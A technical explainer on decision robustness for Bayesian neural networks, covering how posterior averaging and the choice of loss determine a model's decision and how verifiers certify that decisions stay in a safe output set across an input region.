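# Decision robustness: requiring a model's chosen output to stay in a safe set across an input region

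## How a model's outputs become a decision

A predictive model has decision robustness for a stated region of inputs if every input in that region leads to a final output within a stated set of safe outputs. The final output is the one a person or machine acts on, and it is derived from numerical scores. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defined the property for Bayesian neural networks, whose internal parameters follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Such a model amounts to a large collection of networks, and its final output can differ from the output of every network in the collection.

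### From scores to an averaged prediction

A car might use a camera and a classifier to recognize road signs. In this simplified example, the classifier distinguishes only a 50 km/h speed limit, a construction warning and a stop sign. It is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes an image as a list of pixel values, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition with simple non-linear functions between them, and outputs one real number per class. These numbers are the raw scores, or logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the raw scores are 2.3, 2.2 and 0, the three powers are about 9.97, 9.03 and 1, their sum is about 20, and the probabilities are about 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

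This network scores the speed limit only slightly above the construction warning. Another network with the same architecture and training data but a different random start might rank the signs differently. An ordinary classifier's output doesn't show this, because ordinary training produces only one network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes the goal of ordinary training as finding a single best setting of the parameters.

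A Bayesian neural network keeps many settings, each with a probability. Its construction starts from a prior, p(w), which is a distribution over the weights w before any training data come in. The likelihood, p(D | w), measures how probable the labels in the training data D are under the network with weights w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Settings that fit the labels well gain probability, and settings that fit them badly lose it. For a new image x, the model's prediction is a weighted average over all the networks:

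p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. It gives each class y one probability, which reflects both the doubt within single networks and the disagreement between them. (The abbreviation BNN can mislead a newcomer here. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest for verification software, it stands for binary neural networks, whose weights or activations take only the values +1 and −1. One of the contest's benchmarks consists of such networks for German traffic signs.)

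Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, because p(D) requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Practitioners use a substitute, and Wicker and colleagues consider two. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, and adjusts it to make its divergence from the true posterior as small as possible. In a common version each weight has its own mean and variance and no correlation with the others. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a finite set of weight settings instead. It builds a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each setting depends only on the one before, and uses equations from mechanics to move quickly through the space of weights. In the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With S sampled networks w₁ to w_S, the integral above becomes a plain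 average, as Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, write it:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w_s)

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approaches the exact posterior as the chain grows longer. Variational inference generally has no such guarantee, according to *Attacking Bayes* (2024). Its appeal has been speed, but that advantage may be shrinking. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that modern sampling methods take roughly as much computation as the initial training, once each chain has a good starting point, though they acknowledge that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters. With either method, the distribution used is an approximation, so a guarantee about the model's decisions applies to the decisions that follow from that approximation.

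### The decision

A distribution over signs is not yet an action. The car needs one answer, and the best answer depends on what mistakes cost. Let L(y, y*) be the loss, the cost of choosing y when y* is correct. The decision is the output with the lowest expected loss:

ŷ(x) = argmin_y ∫ L(y, y*) p(y* | x, D) dy*

with a sum in place of the integral when the outputs are classes. The rule comes from Bayesian decision theory, the part of statistics that treats choice under uncertainty as the minimisation of expected loss. Statisticians call ŷ the Bayes action.

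For example, suppose the posterior consists of two networks, each with probability one half. Network A is the one above, and Network B returns the same raw scores in reverse order (0, 2.2 and 2.3).

| | Speed limit | Construction | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Network B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average (predictive distribution) | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Expected loss of choosing this class | 0.725 | 0.55 | 0.725 |

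The last row uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for any error and 0 for a correct answer, so the expected loss of choosing a class is one minus its averaged probability. The construction warning has the lowest expected loss and is therefore the decision. Network A alone would choose the speed limit, and Network B alone would choose the stop sign. The construction warning is a close second in both networks and has the highest probability when the two are averaged.

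The result depends on the loss. If the loss for a missed stop sign were ten, the decision would be "stop", even with the same probabilities. The result also depends on when the averaging happens. Averaging the raw scores before applying the softmax gives the construction warning a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.45.

### Adversarial perturbations and distance balls

A camera never delivers quite the same image twice, and some small differences affect a classifier's output far more than others. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the classifier's output although a person sees the same picture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, trace the observation to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015. The problem is still open. The most widely studied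 remedy, adversarial training, adds perturbed images to the training data, but it helps only partly. Reznik and colleagues list four strong, adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These classifiers are right on 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered photographs, but on only 42.2% to 62.3% under attack.

Averaging predictions over a posterior does not make a model immune to attack. There is some evidence that networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo resist attacks better than ordinary networks, but Wicker and colleagues point out that this evidence does not guarantee the robustness of any particular model, and that attackers can also target the uncertainty estimates.

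To state a guarantee, one must say which changes count. The usual answer is a distance ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of a given image x₀. Under the most common measure of distance, the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is

T = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

All pixel values may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction, so the "ball" is a box. This set T is the input region of the guarantee. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 of that range, which Wicker and colleagues use for traffic signs, lets each colour value rise or fall by up to two steps. Other radii are standard elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares models at 4/255 for ImageNet and at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

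The ball is a convenient but rough approximation of "looks the same". A sticker on a stop sign falls outside it because the sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that physical attacks of this general kind made some functions of commercial systems fail every time, but that the overall success rate was much lower than earlier academic work had suggested.

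### Testing and proving

One way to check a classifier over a ball is to attack it, which means searching the ball for an image it misclassifies. Projected gradient descent, a widely used method, works out which change in the pixels would most increase the error and takes a small step in that direction. It then moves any pixel value that has left the ball back to the edge, and repeats. Finding a misclassified image proves that the classifier is not robust there, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better attack might still succeed.

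Test results therefore overstate a model's robustness. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The share of test images that it classifies correctly throughout the ball is at most 75.28%. Testing every image in the ball is not feasible either. The traffic-sign images of Wicker and colleagues have 2,352 colour values each. At a radius of 2/255, each value can take five whole-number levels (fewer at the ends of the scale), which makes about 10 to the power 1,644 different images.

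A verifier proves limits on the output that hold for every image in the ball, rather than testing images one by one. For one image of a 50 km/h sign, Wicker and colleagues computed that the averaged probability of the correct class is at least 0.81 everywhere within 2/255 of the image. Their model had only two classes, so the probability of the wrong class is at most 0.19, and the ball contains no adversarial example.

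How far one can rely on a verifier's answers depends on its soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines both for a verifier that returns true, false or unknown. The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. By these definitions, an attack that returns true whenever its search finds no violation is a complete verifier, because a robust case has no violation to find. It is not sound, however, and soundness is the property that matters for a safety claim. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines completeness more strictly, requiring that a method never return unknown and always be right when it reports a violation.

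The method of Wicker and colleagues is sound but not complete, because methods of this type compute an outer estimate of the possible outputs, which can be too wide. Suppose that a score in a network equals 2h − h, where h lies between 0 and 1. The score equals h, so it is never negative. But a method that bounds the two terms separately finds that 2h lies between 0 and 2 and h lies between 0 and 1, so it places the difference between −1 and 2. This range contains every possible score, but it is too wide to prove that the score is never negative. A failed proof therefore leaves it unknown whether the property holds. To show that the property is false, one needs an input in the region whose output is unsafe.

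Such undecided cases are common even for ordinary networks with fixed weights. Ladner and colleagues report a trial in which α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 contest, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14.33% of the questions about one classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the better of two networks had a proven accuracy of 35.49%, less than half of what Bunzel's best model scores under attack at the same radius. Part of this gap is due to differences between the networks, but it gives some idea of how much lower accuracy is when it requires a proof that no attack exists, rather than just a failure to find one. In a Bayesian network the weights vary as well as the input, which makes the bounds looser and harder to compute.

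The contest's scoring shows how verification researchers weigh these outcomes. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Even with that penalty, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply the required counterexample, and the winner did so once. A program can contain bugs even when the method it implements is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) supplies test cases with hidden counterexamples to help detect such bugs.

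## The definition: every input in the region leads to a safe decision

Wicker and colleagues define decision robustness in one line. Take a Bayesian neural network, a loss, a set T of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, and let ŷ(x) be the decision at input x. The decision is robust if

ŷ(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T

Wicker and colleagues use the same condition in their 2023 preprint and in the version published in the proceedings of the 2024 Formal Methods symposium. They call the pair (T, S) a robustness specification. A claim of decision robustness means little without a stated T and S, since every model passes if S contains every possible output.

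### The parts of the condition

The definition requires a safe decision for all inputs in T, so a single input that leads to an unsafe decision makes the property false, even if a random search would almost never find that input.

The definition also limits the attacker to one image, and the model averages its networks' predictions on that image. Suppose a two-class model consists of two equally probable networks, and T contains only two images. The networks give the right class probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 on one image, and 0.9 and 0.3 on the other. Each image fools one network, but the average is 0.6 both times, so the decision is right. If each network could receive a different image, the attacker could push both probabilities down to 0.3. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker (2021) warns that testing a model with a different image for each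 network makes it look less robust than it is, because nobody could carry out such an attack.

Wicker and colleagues require T to be compact, which here means bounded and including its own edge. A continuous function, such as the averaged probability of a class, then has a lowest and a highest value in T, which a verifier tries to bound. Their method also assumes T is a box. One can enclose a region of another shape in a box, and if the property holds throughout the box, it holds in the region. If the property fails somewhere in the box, it may still hold in the region, because the failing input may lie outside the region.

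Whoever makes the claim chooses S in advance, and the same S applies to every input in T. Meeting the definition does not show that the outputs in S are harmless.

Because ŷ depends on both the posterior and the loss, a certificate no longer applies once an engineer retrains the model, replaces variational inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or increases the loss assigned to a missed stop sign.

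### Where the definition comes from

The idea goes back to work on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which a function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. It has no network weights, but it still yields a predictive distribution and therefore a decision. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, defined "adversarial local safety" as the requirement that the most probable class at a test point x* remain the most probable class throughout T. They distinguished this from a second property, which limits how much the class probabilities may change.

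In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to any loss, and so to regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. They required the decision to stay within a distance δ of the decision at x*. For classification they set δ to zero, which gives the earlier condition.

In the same year, Wicker stated the property for Bayesian neural networks, with a safe set S in place of the comparison with x*. Verifiers of ordinary networks already paired input sets with output sets in this way. Berrada and colleagues also published a method in 2021. According to Wicker and colleagues, it covers part of decision robustness, but only for posteriors that confine the weights to a finite range, which excludes Gaussian posteriors.

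### What a safe set can look like

Wicker and colleagues describe S by linear inequalities:

S = { y : C y + d ≥ 0 }

Here y is the list of output values, C is a matrix and d is a list of constants. Each row of C, together with the matching constant in d, gives one inequality, and y is safe if it satisfies all of them. The set of safe outputs is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

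For a classifier, the usual safe set contains the outputs whose largest entry belongs to the right class. In the earlier example with three road signs, suppose the construction warning is right. Two rows are enough:

y_construction − y_speed ≥ 0

y_construction − y_stop ≥ 0

The averaged probability was 0.45 for the construction warning and 0.275 for each of the others, so both differences are 0.175 and the average lies in S. Network A alone put the speed limit ahead, which violates the first inequality. (Readers who want to implement this should check the signs. Wicker and colleagues print −1 for the true class and +1 for the class an attacker is aiming at, which would count the attacker's success as safe.)

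A classifier's decision is a label, but this S contains lists of probabilities. The difference doesn't matter under the 0-1 loss, because the label is the position of the largest entry, so we could also write S = {construction warning}.

Sometimes several labels are acceptable. In one test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Wicker requires only that the network never recommend a particular dangerous manoeuvre, such as a descent, within a given range of encounters. A safe set of this kind can be non-convex. Suppose "speed limit" and "construction" are acceptable and "stop" is not. The probabilities (0.46, 0.10, 0.44) and (0.10, 0.46, 0.44), listed in that order, are both safe, but their midpoint (0.28, 0.28, 0.44) leads to "stop". No single convex polytope describes this set, so a verifier has to handle it in pieces.

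In regression, S is usually a tolerance band around the correct value. One of the data sets that Wicker and colleagues use concerns the compressive strength of concrete, which the model predicts from eight factors, including the ingredients and the age of the concrete. If the true strength is 40 megapascals and an error of 5 is tolerable, S is the interval from 35 to 45, or as inequalities:

y − 35 ≥ 0

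45 − y ≥ 0

Under squared loss, the decision is the mean of the predictive distribution, so the property holds if that mean stays between 35 and 45 for every input in T. An engineer who worries only about overestimating the strength could drop the lower bound.

Wicker and colleagues also use a safe set in which no class has a probability above a threshold τ:

S = { p : pᵢ ≤ τ for every class i }

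It certifies that the model stays unsure, which is what we want when an input belongs to none of its classes. In one test, a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was shown pictures of clothing. With τ = 0.4 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the method guaranteed that no attacker could force a confident answer up to a radius of 0.06, but it could guarantee nothing at 0.10.

They set τ to 0.55 for their two-class traffic-sign model. The two probabilities sum to 1, so this threshold keeps both between 0.45 and 0.55. The model provably stayed unsure throughout the region around 398 of 400 images of random noise, 8 of 10 nonsense signs and 9 of 10 signs from other countries. The two sets of signs are very small. A model that always answered 50-50 would also pass these tests, so the results need to be read alongside the model's 72% accuracy on real signs.

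This safe set restricts the averaged probabilities but not the label. Under the 0-1 loss, the model still picks a class even when no class has a high probability. To make the guarantee cover the decision, one can add "abstain" as an output with its own loss and define the safe set as {abstain}. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.45, choosing a class with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining has the lowest expected loss whenever every p is below 0.55.

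### Safe outputs or stable outputs

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, a method for certifying Bayesian neural networks, use a relative condition like that of Patanè and colleagues. For a reference input x* in T and a threshold γ > 0, the model is robust if

‖ŷ(x) − ŷ(x*)‖ ≤ γ for all x ∈ T

This condition does not depend on the correct answer. Suppose a model predicts 60 megapascals for every input in T, while the true strength is about 40. The decision never changes, so the model satisfies the relative condition for any γ, but it fails the absolute condition with S = [35, 45] at every input. Similarly, a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign throughout the ball around an image is robust in the relative sense.

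A model can also pass the absolute test and fail the relative one. If it predicts 36 at x* and 44 elsewhere in T, both predictions are within [35, 45], but they differ by 8, which exceeds the limit if γ is 5.

The relative condition is the absolute condition with the safe set defined as all outputs within γ of ŷ(x*). Because this set is centred on the model's own decision, defining it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This is useful for a system in use, where inputs arrive without labels, but someone still has to establish separately that the decision at x* is right.

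If a classifier's decision is correct at x* and doesn't change within T, it is correct throughout T, provided that the right answer is the same everywhere in T. For regression, the error at x* adds to the change in the prediction across T. If the prediction at x* is off by at most 2 and moves by at most 3 within T, every prediction in T is within 5 of the correct value for x*.

### How to read the published numbers

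For a given specification, decision robustness is either true or false. Wicker writes its value as 1 or 0, with nothing in between. Yet Wicker and colleagues report bounds on a quantity labelled D_safe, and their results contain figures such as 0.81. The label suggests a probability of being safe, but the bounds concern something else. For each output i they satisfy

Dᵢ(lower) ≤ E[ sᵢ(f(x, w)) ] ≤ Dᵢ(upper) for all x ∈ T

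Here f(x, w) is the raw output of the network with weights w, and E is the average over the posterior. For classification, s is the softmax, so the bounds limit the averaged probability of a class. For regression, s leaves the output unchanged, so the bounds limit the prediction. In the concrete example, D_safe would be in megapascals.

The 0.81 in the traffic-sign example is therefore a lower bound on a class probability. It does not mean that the decision has an 81% chance of being safe, or that 81% of the images in the ball are safe. With two classes, any lower bound above 0.5 proves that the decision is right for every image in the ball, so a bound of 0.51 would have proved the same property with a smaller margin.

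With more than two classes, a lower bound above 0.5 for the right class is sufficient but not necessary. The property also holds if that lower bound exceeds the upper bound for every other class. For example, a lower bound of 0.40 proves the property if no other class can exceed 0.35. If another class has an upper bound of 0.42, the bounds neither prove nor disprove the property, because the two extremes may never occur at the same input.

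Averages of these bounds are easy to misread too, because they don't show how many inputs have a proof. For 1,000 MNIST digits, Wicker and colleagues compare the mean lower bound for the right class with 0.5 and conclude that the network is robust "on average" at a radius of 0.075. If the bound were 0.95 for half the digits and 0.15 for the other half, the mean would be 0.55, although only half would pass the threshold. The share of inputs with a proof is more informative. For the traffic signs, Wicker and colleagues certified 53.8% of 250 test images as correctly classified throughout a radius of 2/255.

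(Probabilistic robustness, which they define alongside decision robustness, really is a probability: the chance that a network drawn from the posterior maps all of T into S.)

### Ties

Under the definition, each input x has exactly one best output ŷ(x), but in practice two classes can tie for the lowest expected loss.

For a classifier with 0-1 loss, the margin is the averaged probability of the right class minus the highest averaged probability of any other class. If the smallest margin in T is positive, every decision in T is right. If it is negative, at least one is wrong. If it is zero, the result depends on how one treats ties.

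Wicker allows any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the class that comes first in the list. Blaas and colleagues exclude ties by requiring a margin strictly above zero. The polytope's inequalities use ≥, so a tie counts as safe even when the software would break it in favour of the wrong class. The cautious solution is to require every minimiser to lie in S, which for the right-class set means replacing ≥ with >.

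In regression, squared loss never produces a tie because the mean is its only minimiser, but absolute loss can have infinitely many minimisers. If the predictive distribution puts half its probability on 30 and half on 50, every number from 30 to 50 minimises the expected absolute loss. With S = [35, 45], only the minimisers from 35 to 45 are safe, so we can't say whether the property holds until we choose a tie-breaking rule.

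### Regions with more than one right answer

The definition uses the same S for all of T, so it works best where the correct answer is also the same for all of T. That assumption is reasonable for a small ball around a photograph of a road sign, since a person sees the same sign in every image, but it is less obviously reasonable in other cases.

In the collision-avoidance benchmark of Wicker and colleagues, a network advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or outputs "clear of conflict". The right advice depends on the geometry of the encounter, so it changes from "clear of conflict" to a turn somewhere in the input space. If T contains such a change, even a perfect model fails when S = {clear of conflict}. If S also includes the turn, the perfect model passes, but so does a model that gives the two outputs the wrong way round.

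The same happens in regression. Suppose the true strength of the concrete rises from 36 to 48 megapascals over the range of ages in T. A band that allows only predictions within 5 of 40 excludes the correct prediction of 48. A band wide enough to allow an error of 5 at both ends runs from 31 to 53, so it also allows a prediction of 53 where the true strength is 36.

One remedy is to divide T along the boundary and give each part its own safe set. Another is to let the safe set vary with the input and require ŷ(x) ∈ S(x), which goes beyond the published definition. If the exact boundary is unknown, one can exclude a strip around it from the claim.

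To analyse probabilistic robustness, Wicker and colleagues divided the collision-avoidance inputs into 1.8 million boxes, sized to match the spacing of the labelled examples. For decision robustness they used larger regions, with a radius of 0.125 in each input. These regions look large enough to contain several labelled examples, and the definition doesn't ensure that the labels agree, so some failures may come from the specification instead of the model.

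### One input, or one network

If T contains only the point x*, the absolute condition requires only that the decision at x* be safe. With the right-class set, this is ordinary correctness, and the share of test points that pass is the model's accuracy. Every model satisfies the relative condition, because ŷ(x*) is at distance zero from itself. Enlarging T can make both conditions harder to satisfy, but never easier.

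The posterior can also shrink to a point, with all its probability on one setting of the weights. The average over networks is then that single network's output. Under the 0-1 loss, decision robustness becomes the standard robustness of an ordinary classifier, which verifiers have long checked. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so for a single network, comparing probabilities gives the same decision as comparing raw scores.

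If the loss penalises some errors, such as missing a stop sign, more heavily than others, this link no longer holds even for a single network, because the decision may not be the class with the highest score.

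## Why the choice of loss changes what is certified

Changing the loss can turn decision robustness from true to false even if the posterior and every predicted probability stay the same.

### Losses for numerical predictions

Squared loss charges (y − c)² for predicting c when y is correct. Its expected value has two parts:

E[(y − c)²] = variance of y + (c − mean of y)²

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best prediction is the mean.

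The absolute loss of predicting c when the outcome is y is |y − c|. If c increases by a small step h, the loss rises by h for outcomes below c and falls by h for outcomes above it. Increasing c lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above c, so the best prediction is the median.

The quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, is α per unit when the prediction is too low and 1 − α per unit when it is too high, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Raising the prediction from c by a small amount h increases the expected loss by (1 − α)h times the probability that the true value is below c, and reduces it by αh times the probability that the true value is above c. The two balance when the probability below c equals α, so the best prediction is the α-quantile. At α = 0.9, the loss for an underestimate is nine times the loss for an overestimate of the same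 size.

Suppose the safe set is S = [−1, 1] and, for every input in T, a model assigns probability 0.6 to y = 0 and 0.4 to y = 10.

| Loss | Decision | Value | In S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Mean | 4 | No |
| Absolute | Median | 0 | Yes |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.9-quantile | 10 | No |

For c between 0 and 10, the expected absolute loss is 0.6c + 0.4(10 − c) = 4 + 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 0. The expected quantile loss is 0.06c + 0.36(10 − c) = 3.6 − 0.3c, which is lowest at c = 10. The model has decision robustness under absolute loss but not under the other two.

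The gaps can be just as wide for realistic distributions. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, works out the best forecasts for a volatile asset price, modelled as the square of a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance σ². The best forecast is σ² under squared loss, 0.455σ² under absolute loss, and 2.366σ² when the loss is the error divided by the forecast. When the loss is the error divided by the actual price, the best forecast is the smallest one allowed.

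A verifier therefore has to bound a different quantity for each loss. For squared loss, it bounds the mean over T. For absolute loss with S = [a, b], it is enough to show two things for every x in T:

P(y < a | x) < 0.5 and P(y ≤ b | x) > 0.5

The first condition rules out a median below a, and the second rules out a median above b. The same conditions apply to the α-quantile, with α in place of 0.5. In the example, the outcome is at most 1 with probability 0.6, so the median is at most 1 but the 0.9-quantile is above 1.

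None of these decisions is safer than the others in general. If the 10 in the example became 1,000, the mean would rise from 4 to 400 and the median would stay at 0. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) lists this robustness to outliers as an advantage of the quantile loss over squared loss. But the median can also jump. Suppose the probability of y = 10 ranges from 0.40 to 0.55 over T, and S = [−1, 6]. The mean then ranges from 4 to 5.5 and stays in S, but the median jumps from 0 to 10, outside S, when the probability passes one half.

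### Certifying a median

Adams and colleagues certify only the two standard decisions, the mean and the most probable class. Wicker and colleagues focus on the same two, but an appendix to their preprint outlines extensions to the median and to unequal costs.

Their method samples groups of similar networks. For each group, it calculates the posterior probability and a range that contains the outputs of all the group's networks for all inputs in T. To bound the median from below, one sorts the groups by the lower ends of their ranges and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches one half. Any part of the posterior outside the groups counts as having the lowest outputs, so the groups must cover more than half of the posterior.

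For example, suppose five groups have a probability of 0.18 each, which leaves 0.10 uncovered, and the lower ends of their ranges are 31, 33, 36, 38 and 41. The running total is 0.10 before the first group, 0.28 after it, 0.46 after the second and 0.64 after the third. Networks with outputs below 36 have a total probability of at most 0.46, so the median output is at least 36 for every input in T. (The printed rule stops one group earlier and returns 33, which is also valid but looser.)

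This procedure ranks the networks' outputs, but the loss applies to y, which also includes measurement noise. Regression models usually treat y as the network's output plus Gaussian noise with mean zero. This noise does not change the mean of y, but it can move the median. Suppose the networks output 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so the median output is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the median of y is about 1.9, which lies outside S = [−1, 1]. The median output could then be certified as safe even though the decision, which is the median of y, is not. To avoid this, one can bound P(y < a | x) and P(y ≤ b | x) with the noise included. Each is an average over the posterior, which is the kind of quantity the method already bounds.

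### Unequal costs in classification

Under the 0-1 loss, the decision is the class i with the highest averaged probability pᵢ. Suppose a classifier reports either "hazard" or "no hazard", and the probability of a hazard ranges from 0.05 to 0.20 over T. The decision is "no hazard" for every input, so the model is robust for S = {no hazard}. Now suppose a missed hazard has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If the hazard probability is p, deciding "no hazard" has an expected loss of 10p and deciding "hazard" has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/11, or about 0.09, which lies inside the range. Some inputs in T now lead to "hazard" and others to "no hazard", so the model is no longer robust, although its probabilities have not changed.

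| Cost of a miss (a false alarm costs 1) | Hazard probability at which the decision flips | Decision over T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Always "no hazard" |
| 3 | 0.25 | Always "no hazard" |
| 10 | 0.09 | Depends on the input |
| 30 | 0.03 | Always "hazard" |

At a cost of 30, the model is robust again, but for the opposite safe set, S = {hazard}.

The rule for unequal costs that Wicker and colleagues give uses a cost Kᵢ for each class. If Kᵢ is the cost of wrongly predicting class i, the expected loss of predicting it is

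Kᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and the decision is the class for which this is smallest. With two classes, 1 − p₀ equals p₁, so class 1 is better when K₁(1 − p₁) < K₀p₁. Solving for p₁ gives

p₁ > K₁ / (K₀ + K₁)

In the hazard example, K is 1 for "hazard" and 10 for "no hazard", which gives 1/11 again.

Wicker and colleagues give a more general threshold, Kᵢ divided by the sum of all the costs, and consider the decision certified if the lower bound on pᵢ reaches it. This test works only for two classes. With three classes, equal costs and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is 1/3, so the first two classes both pass. The decision is the first class, but a lower bound of 0.35 on the second class's probability would wrongly certify the second.

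With three or more classes, one has to compare the expected losses themselves. If Lᵢ is a lower bound on pᵢ over T and Uⱼ is an upper bound on pⱼ, then class i is the decision throughout T if, for every other class j,

Kᵢ(1 − Lᵢ) < Kⱼ(1 − Uⱼ)

A single threshold also works if it is high enough. Since pⱼ can't exceed 1 − pᵢ, the condition Lᵢ > Kᵢ / (Kᵢ + K_min) is sufficient, where K_min is the smallest cost among the other classes. With equal costs, the threshold is one half.

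Costs often depend on the correct class as well as the predicted one. A missed stop sign, for instance, may cost ten whatever the car takes it for. One then needs a matrix in which C(i, k) is the cost of predicting i when k is correct, and the expected loss of predicting i is the sum of C(i, k)pₖ over all k. Class i is at least as good as class j if

Σₖ [C(j, k) − C(i, k)] pₖ ≥ 0

This is a linear inequality in the averaged probabilities, so it fits the polytope form of a safe set. Changing the loss changes the coefficients, which moves the sides of the polytope.

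Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that with unequal costs it can be best to act as if a less probable class were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it gains 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

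That poses a problem for a certificate if the amount varies within T. The probability of fraud could be 10% throughout T, and the best decision would still change from "approve" to "refuse" as the amount rises. The usual definition of the decision uses one loss for all inputs, so to handle this case a verifier would have to let the costs vary with x.

Costs can also define the safe set instead of the loss. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) certify classifiers that add random noise to an input many times and return the most frequent class. Their cost matrix determines which mistakes the certificate must rule out, such as reading a malignant tumour as benign, but the classifier still returns the most frequent class. Because the certificate can ignore harmless mistakes, its radius is at least as large as the standard one.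 The certified radius depends only on which mistakes have a cost above zero, although the size of the costs affects the total cost that Xin and colleagues calculate over a test set.

The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose the hazard in the earlier example is real, so "no hazard" is the mistake to rule out. A classifier that returns the most probable class makes this mistake throughout T, whatever costs are used to define S. If the loss assigns the mistake a cost of 30, the same probabilities lead to "hazard" throughout T.

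### Two good actions with a bad average

A car approaches an obstacle that it can pass on either side. Its model assigns a probability of one half each to steering 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. Under squared loss, the decision is the mean, which is straight ahead.

Whether a certificate detects the problem depends on S. If S contains every angle from −40 to 40 degrees, perhaps because an engineer wanted to exclude only extreme steering, the decision is safe by definition and is certified even though the car hits the obstacle. Certification fails, as it should, only if S excludes the middle angles, for example if S consists of the angles from −35 to −25 degrees and from 25 to 35 degrees. No single convex polytope can represent such a set.

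A loss that is 0 for errors of up to a few degrees and 1 for larger errors may avoid the collision. Gneiting explains that the best prediction is then the angle with the most probability within that distance of it. If each turn is a narrow cluster of angles, the decision falls within the more probable cluster. It may still switch from left to right somewhere in T if the probabilities are close. That switch is acceptable under the two-part safe set, but it violates the relative condition on how far the decision may move. Absolute loss doesn't rule out the collision, because when the two turns are equally probable, every angle between them is a median.

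Antonelo, Couto and Möller (2025), in *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*, describe the same danger for driving software that learns by imitation. If the training data contain both left and right turns at similar junctions, the software may average them, drive straight on and crash. This did not happen in their simulation, where the software that could represent only one option mostly drove around the same one or two blocks. The version that could represent several options covered the whole town but ran more red lights.

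*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) reports a measurable but limited effect on real roads. Each model drove three times past three places where a side road branched off. An ordinary regression model swerved towards the side road in 89% of passes, while four of the five models that can represent several options did so in 33% to 44%. Nine passes per model is a small sample, and the models with several options drove no better overall, because the choice mattered at only a few intersections. The effect can be larger where alternative paths are common. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% fewer quadrotor collisions from averaging within each group of similar paths instead of over all paths.

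### When the loss is wrong

One objection to decision robustness is that it inherits any error in the loss. Suppose an engineer sets the cost of a missed hazard at 3 when the true cost is 30. If the hazard probability stays between 0.05 and 0.20 throughout T, a verifier can correctly prove that the decision is always "no hazard". Under the true costs, the best decision is always "hazard", so the proof is valid but certifies the wrong behaviour.

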